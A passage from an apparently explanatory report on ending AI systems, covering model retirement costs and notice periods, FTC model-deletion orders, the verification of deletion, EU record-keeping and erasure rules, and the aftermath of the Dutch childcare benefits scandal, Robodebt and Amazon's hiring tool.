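However, keeping old models costs money. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to their number, and that it retires old ones to free capacity for new releases. A commenter on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* asks how OpenAI then manages to offer around a hundred models. Part of the answer is that OpenAI also retires many models. Its list has more than 30 entries for models due to end between December 2026 and April 2027.

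Keeping an old model running is more affordable when more people share the cost. Suppose its servers cost €200,000 a month, however few people use it. That is €2 each for 100,000 subscribers, which many of GPT-4o's admirers would presumably have paid, but €400 each for 500 researchers and small firms. Even if users would cover the cost, the provider may refuse to keep the model, because it could earn more by running a new one on the same servers.

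OpenAI says that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown date. This option suits well-funded organisations better than academic researchers. Researchers could make do with much less, such as a few weeks' access each year, because they rarely need an answer within seconds. Another comment on the preservation commitments suggests restarting old models occasionally, arguing that most of the cost comes from serving millions of users. A reply objects that this would cost nearly as much as running them all the time. Anthropic offers access to Opus 3 by request, which suggests that at least one model can stay available to a small group.

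Security and harm are better reasons to retire a model than cost alone. An old model may lack newer protections, as GPT-4o lacked some of GPT-5.2's guardrails, and the provider must keep staff working on its defences for a shrinking number of users. Giving approved researchers limited access is less risky than keeping the model in a public app.

The reason for retiring a model should affect how quickly it happens. If the model is dangerous, the provider should suspend or recall it, publish the reason and accept that customers will have little time to adjust. If it is merely old or expensive, customers should have enough time to test a replacement, and the provider should not switch them to another model without their consent. In either case, the provider does not have to keep the model available to the public forever.

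### Rules on notice

The companies promised the notice periods above voluntarily and can shorten them. A large customer can negotiate a longer period in its contract, but a person with a monthly subscription usually has to accept the standard terms.

Article 20 of China's 2026 measures on human-like interactive services, which cover AI companions, requires providers to notify users when a service ends. This lets people who are attached to a service, as GPT-4o's users were, prepare for its loss. The requirement does not oblige providers to keep the service running, and it does not help a hospital whose triage tool depends on a retired model.

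A duty that applies only when a service ends could also fail to cover the change that upset GPT-4o's users. In August 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI replaced the model inside ChatGPT but kept ChatGPT running, so a provider in a similar position might argue that no service had ended.

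## Deletion, records and repair after a system ends

An AI system that no longer runs can leave behind a model built from data that the organisation running it had no right to use, logs that somebody will need in court, and people who are still repaying debts they never owed. The organisation may have to delete the model, keep the logs and repair the harm to those people. These duties can conflict, because deleting everything would also destroy the evidence of what the organisation did.

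### Three American deletion orders

A deletion order requires a company to destroy a model or algorithm built from unlawfully obtained data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has used such orders because a company that deletes only the data keeps much of what it gained from it. Commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote in 2021 that the order against the photo company Everalbum made the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception", as quoted in World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*. The commission had previously let offenders keep their algorithms.

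Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photos. The FTC alleged that the company switched on face recognition for most users without asking, and kept photos it had promised to delete when users closed their accounts. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo ran a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. According to the FTC, they collected children's data without parental permission.

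The third company, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, used face recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers because of them. All three companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

| | Everalbum, 2021 | WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Rite Aid, 2024 |
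|---|---|---|---|
| Data to delete | Photos and videos of users who had left, in 30 days; face data of users who had not consented, in 90 days | Children's data without parental consent, in 30 days | All customer photos and videos used with the system, in 45 days |
| Models to delete | In 90 days | In 90 days | In 45 days |
| Proof of deletion | Sworn statements | Sworn statement on the models, and a written account of how the companies notified parents and how many accounts they notified | Sworn statement, and any replies from third parties |
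| Other terms | Consent before any new use of face recognition on US users | $1.5 million penalty | Five-year ban on face recognition in its stores |

Everalbum's terms come from the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*. The law firm Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) quotes the WW order, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) describes the account WW and Kurbo had to give of their notices to parents.

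The Everalbum and WW orders cover any model developed "in whole or in part" with the data in question, and Rite Aid's covers any model "derived in whole or in part" from it. A company therefore can't keep a model by mixing in lawfully obtained data. The order in *United States v. Edmodo, LLC*, a 2023 case about an education platform, uses almost the same definition as WW's.

Only the Rite Aid order deals in detail with copies that other companies hold. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 2024) gave Rite Aid 60 days to identify everyone who had received the photos or models, tell them to delete their copies and demand written confirmation. Rite Aid also had to pass their replies on to the FTC. But the order excludes government bodies, so Rite Aid did not have to ask the police to delete any customer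 photos it had given them.

### Why outsiders can hardly verify deletion

Everalbum later renamed itself Paravision and sold face recognition to businesses and governments. The FTC agreed to publish the company's compliance report after the campaign group World Privacy Forum asked for more openness, according to the group's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*.

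Paravision filed the report in 2022. Its one sentence on deletion says the company had sent the FTC statements confirming that it deleted the required data. The report also says Paravision did not train the technology it sells on data from the Ever app. Nothing in the published report lets a reader check either claim, though both may well be true. Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision* reports that the company had said the deletion was done even before the order became final.

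Even an inspector inside the company would find it hard to confirm that a model had been deleted. A model is a file, and an engineer can copy it to a backup or a laptop in minutes, so finding no copy on the company's servers does not show that none exists.

The inspector would also have to trace any models derived from the original. Suppose the provider of a hospital triage tool trained version 1 on patient records it had no right to use. It made version 2 by training version 1 further, then trained version 3 from scratch to imitate version 2's scores. An order against models developed "in part" with the patient records clearly covers version 2. It probably covers version 3 too, although that model's training data included none of the patient records. Version 3's file may not reveal the connection, so the inspector would have to rely on the provider's own training records.

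Researchers can sometimes test whether a model learned from particular records by checking whether its predictions on them are unusually confident. The test gives only a probability, and it requires both the model and the records, which the company has had to destroy.

The FTC therefore relies mainly on the penalties for lying. It can demand more records from Everalbum within ten days and interview its staff, and a false sworn statement is a crime. This probably deters most companies, but the FTC will catch a dishonest one only if an employee talks or an investigator already suspects something. Under Rite Aid's order, outside assessors must check the company's data security, while the company itself confirms the deletion. An assessor who examined storage logs and training records before the deadline would provide better evidence.

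### What European authorities may order

In the EU, national data protection authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Their joint body, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), issued an opinion in December 2024 on AI models trained on unlawfully processed personal data. According to Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal* (2024), an authority may fine the developer, temporarily limit its processing, or order it to erase part or all of the dataset, or the model itself. Erasing the model has to be proportionate, and the authority should consider whether the developer could retrain it instead.

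As worded, the American orders contain no such test, so a single unlawful photo could be enough to require a model's deletion. That hardly matters for a small model that a company can rebuild in a week. But if a general-purpose model cost hundreds of millions of euros to train and thousands of businesses depend on it, a European authority would probably order something milder than deletion. The models trained on the most people's data may therefore be the least likely to be deleted.

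No widely noticed order from a European authority in 2025 or 2026 required the destruction of a whole model. The better-known measures stopped the use of data. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. In 2026, it issued an emergency ban on Amazon's processing of data about more than 1,800 workers at a warehouse near Rome, according to the law firm Schjødt. The authority had fined OpenAI €15 million over its handling of personal data, but the Court of Rome annulled the fine on March 18, 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

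Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) oversees many of the large American technology companies in the EU. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews five years of supervising AI, during which the DPC gave companies recommendations. On December 4, its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) announced that the DPC had been talking to several global companies about AI agents and model training. If such talks prevent unlawful training, they do more good than a later deletion order. But they take place in private, so outsiders can't judge what the companies conceded.

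Many organisations have trouble erasing even ordinary records. McCann FitzGerald's *Delete and Disclose* reports that 32 authorities collected answers from 764 organisations in a European review of the right to erasure. ECOVIS's *RegRally Insights* (2026) reports that difficulties included deleting data from backups and from outside contractors. Companies that can't find every copy of a customer's address will probably have the same trouble with copies of a model.

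### What has to be kept, and for how long

Article 18 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep its technical documentation, its quality management records and its declaration of conformity available to the authorities for ten years. This duty does not apply yet, and neither do the Act's other duties for high-risk systems.

The provider must keep the documents for ten years after putting the system on the market, regardless of when people stop using it. If a hospital retires a tool two years after it goes on the market, the provider must keep the documents for another eight. The Swedish benefits model ran for about twelve years, so under this rule its documents could have been deleted about two years before it stopped running.

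The provider may also go out of business. Rite Aid was bankrupt when it agreed to its deletion order, and it closed its last stores in October 2025. The AI Act leaves each member state to decide how to keep a bankrupt provider's documents available.

The documentation describes how the system was supposed to work. Someone who wants to challenge a decision also needs to know what the system did in that case, which the logs record. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law sets a different rule.

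Six months is short compared with the time a legal claim can take. Suppose the triage tool gives a man with sepsis a score of 4, he loses a leg, and his lawyer writes to the hospital fourteen months later. The hospital probably still has his medical file, but it may no longer have the log that shows which version of the tool scored him, what data it received and whether a nurse tried to overrule it.

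The EU's new product liability directive makes this gap more important. It covers software and is due to apply to products sold after December 9, 2026. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and the general cut-off is ten years after the product went on sale. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. But a company that lawfully deleted its logs after six months has none to disclose, so the presumption may not apply, which might give companies an incentive to delete early.

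Lawmakers could require providers and deployers to keep logs of an AI system's decisions for as long as somebody can sue over them. This would mean storing sensitive health data for years, so it makes sense only for decisions that can seriously harm someone.

### When the same data must be erased and kept

Suppose an authority finds that a benefits agency trained its risk score on medical records it had no right to use, and orders the agency to erase the records and the model within 90 days. Over five years, the agency used the score to select 30,000 of 600,000 claims for checking. Some of the claimants whose claims were selected want to sue for discrimination, but they need the records and the model to prove it.

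The conflict shrinks once the agency considers each item separately:

| What the agency holds | Why erase it | Why keep it | Possible solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records used in training | The agency had no right to them | An expert may need to test how they affected the scores | Erase them, except for a sealed sample if a court requires one |
| The model | It came partly from those records | Nobody can recalculate a disputed score without it | Remove it from the agency's computers and leave one sealed copy with a third party |
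| Files on the 30,000 selected claims | They contain personal data | Claimants need them as evidence | Keep them, but block caseworkers' access |
| Files on the other 570,000 claims, as used by the score | The agency no longer needs them for checks | Proof of discrimination requires a comparison group | Keep a random sample without names |
| Technical documentation | It may contain a few names | The ten-year duty | Remove the names and keep the rest |

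The GDPR's right to erasure does not cover data that an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with a legal claim. People who need their data for a claim can also ask the organisation to store it without otherwise using it.

The FTC's order against Everalbum contains the most practical model. The company could keep material that another law required it to preserve, including evidence in pending litigation, but it had to tell the FTC in detail what it was keeping and which legal duty applied. Once that duty ended, the company had 30 days to delete the material and swear that it had done so. These terms prevent a company from using possible litigation as an excuse to keep everything indefinitely.

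A sealed copy is compatible with a deletion order if the order's purpose is to stop the company from profiting, since the company can't use or sell the copy. But it does little for a patient who wants her medical record gone, which is a reason to keep the copy small and set an end date. A developer that has promised to preserve its models' weights, as Anthropic has, would need to make an exception for deletion orders.

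An exception for pending litigation does not protect people who have not sued yet. A customer whom Rite Aid wrongly accused in 2018 might not know that face recognition was involved, because the company did not tell customers it used the technology. The order's duties to notify customers and answer complaints apply to systems Rite Aid might use in future. Unless a law prohibited it, the company had to delete the photos within 45 days, and those photos could have included the image that caused the false accusation.

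It would be fairer to notify people first, give them perhaps 90 days to request their records, and then delete the rest. Rite Aid did not know the name of everyone it had misidentified, but it could have put up notices in its stores.

### Six kinds of residue and a checklist

Even after an organisation has dealt with the data and the model, other effects can persist. Frimpong calls them "AI debris" and distinguishes six kinds, each with a question that an auditor could try to answer:

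| Kind of debris | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do outsiders still distrust the institution, even if the system never affected them? |
| Accountability | Can the institution name who is responsible for repairing the harm today? |
| Capability | Could staff do the task competently without the system? |
| Data | Do current records still contain the system's classifications? |
| Procedural | Does the way people work still assume that the system's outputs exist? |
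| Equity | Are particular people still suffering from its past decisions? |

These problems need different remedies. If the benefits agency's caseworkers have forgotten how to assess a claim, they need training. If its files still contain a "high risk" label for someone, an engineer has to find and remove it. Neither remedy helps a claimant who lost her home after an unjustified investigation.

Frimpong also proposes a checklist of 13 steps, each with documents that an auditor can inspect. The organisation first records why it is ending the system, preserves its outputs and decision logs, and documents what people actually used it for. It then reviews incidents and near misses, and looks for corrupted data, leftover routines, lost skills, distrust and exclusion. Next, it gives people a way to challenge past decisions, names an officer responsible for the remaining risk, corrects the problems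 it found and informs the public, and finally it archives the lessons.

The responsible officer appears too late in the checklist, at the tenth step, after the reviews and the appeals process, so nobody in particular is responsible for the first nine steps. The checklist also requires an appeals channel but does not clearly require the organisation to find the people it harmed, who may not know that a system was involved. The second step requires the organisation to preserve data, which could conflict with an order to delete it.

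Frimpong concedes that few organisations would adopt the checklist voluntarily, because they would have to record evidence that others could use against them. Frimpong thinks regulators or large buyers would have to impose it, with some protection for honest disclosure, as in aviation. It makes sense to shield an engineer who reports a mistake, but the protection would go too far if it also shielded the agency from having to compensate the people it harmed.

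The account rests on two illustrative cases, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Amazon's hiring tool. In the Dutch case, Frimpong finds documented evidence of legitimacy, accountability and equity debris, but almost any public scandal leaves distrust, disputed blame and uncompensated victims. For Amazon, Frimpong only infers that any debris exists. As Frimpong presents them, neither case documents the three kinds of debris most specific to automation: lost skills, corrupted data and leftover routines.

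### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to flag childcare benefit applications as possible fraud. The model treated dual nationality as a risk factor. The authority often ordered wrongly accused families to repay tens of thousands of euros, which drove some into bankruptcy. After a parliamentary inquiry published its findings, the cabinet resigned in January 2021.

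Frimpong, citing Amnesty International, reports that the families' troubles indirectly led youth services to remove children from their homes in more than 1,600 instances. The link is disputed. In 2022, Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar ones and did not find that the scandal had generally made such measures more likely.

The known number of victims grew long after the system ended. The inquiry estimated 26,000 families in 2020. By 2025, roughly 70,000 parents had applied for redress, and officials had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000, so the minimum payments total over €1.2 billion. Six years after the authority stopped using the model, many parents were still waiting for a decision on larger losses.

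Redress took so long partly because officials had to reconstruct each family's case from old files. The government introduced the flat payment to speed up the process. It gives some families more than they lost and others far less, but a family in debt may prefer €30,000 now to an exact sum in five years.

The scandal also left data debris that Frimpong does not discuss. The tax authority kept a separate list of about 270,000 suspected fraudsters. People could stay on it for years without knowing, and officials refused payment plans to some of them. The authority shut the list down in 2020, and the Dutch data protection authority later fined it €3.7 million.

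The AI Act's rules on records would have helped these families only partly. Documents on a system introduced in 2013 would have had to be kept until 2023, but the claims continued well beyond that. The minimum period for keeping logs would have expired before most families knew what had happened to them.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was simpler than the Dutch model and used no machine learning. An automated calculation spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported.

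Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months and then received benefits for six months while she had no job. The calculation assigned her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, including the 13 in which she had truthfully reported none, and so treated her as overpaid. To disprove the debt, she had to find payslips that could be several years old.

When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of A$751 million, or just under A$2,000 each on average.

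The government had to refund the A$751 million, drop the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation, including legal costs. In September 2025, after a royal commission had exposed more of what officials knew, it agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. The two compensation payments would average roughly A$1,350 for each of the 433,000 people, before legal costs.

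The government announced refunds in May 2020, six months after conceding in court that one of these debts was unlawful. This was much faster than in the Netherlands. A likely reason is that every debt based on averaged income had the same flaw, so officials could search their records for such debts without reassessing each person's case. This is a strong argument for recording which decisions relied on a system. Without those records, the agency would have had to wait for hundreds of thousands of people to complain.

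The refunds removed false debts from the agency's accounts, but they could not undo years of stress or the visits from debt collectors. The royal commission reported in 2023, and in 2024 the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct 97 times between them. In Frimpong's terms, the government repaired much of the data debris years before it dealt with the accountability debris, and only after lawsuits and a public inquiry.

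### Amazon's hiring tool

No such inquiry followed when Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool developed between 2014 and 2017. The tool rated applicants from one to five stars, based on ten years of hiring in which most of those hired for technical jobs were men. It learned to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon dropped the project because it could not reliably correct this bias, although a reduced version remained in limited use into 2018.

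Almost everything the public knows about Amazon's recruiting tool comes from a 2018 Reuters report. Reuters wrote that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but did not rely on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. No outsider audited the tool, and Amazon has not published a review.

Nobody outside the company can therefore tell how many women received a low score, or whether any of them missed out on a job because of it. The tool may have distorted recruiters' idea of a good CV, or it may have had no effect. Frimpong treats the lack of evidence as a finding, and rightly presents the case as plausible rather than proven. The case does show that an organisation can end a biased system and leave the people it scored with no way to find out what happened.

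### Does ending a system without a review meet the duty?

Amazon's tool may have had little effect on anyone, in which case a review would have found little to repair. A system whose decisions stay in force after it stops can leave more to repair. A debt that Robodebt calculated in 2018 remained in force after the government stopped averaging incomes in 2019. If the government had done nothing more than switch off the calculation, people would have gone on repaying money they did not owe.

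The AI Act's duties to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system do not require a deployer to reopen decisions it made with that system. Sweden's data protection authority closed its investigation of the benefits model without issuing an order after the agency had stopped using the model. Ending its use protected future applicants but did not by itself help the people the model had wrongly singled out over twelve years.

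A public agency should therefore have to review past decisions before it can claim to have dealt with a harmful system. The main objection is the staff time this would take. If the benefits agency spent half an hour on each of its 30,000 selected claims, the review would take 15,000 hours, or about nine years of one person's work.

The agency could start with a random sample. If caseworkers reopened 400 claims and found 20 wrong decisions, that would suggest an error rate of about 5%, or 1,500 wrong decisions in total, with a probable range of 1,000 to 2,300. That would justify reviewing all the claims, or at least those that resemble the 20. If they found none, the true rate would very likely be below 1%, and the agency could reasonably write to the selected claimants and reopen a case only on request.

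Caseworkers in such a review should not have made the original decisions or see the old scores. Some claimants will turn out to owe money even though the agency unfairly selected them using the score. The agency, or possibly a court, then has to decide whether to collect a genuine debt that the agency found unlawfully.
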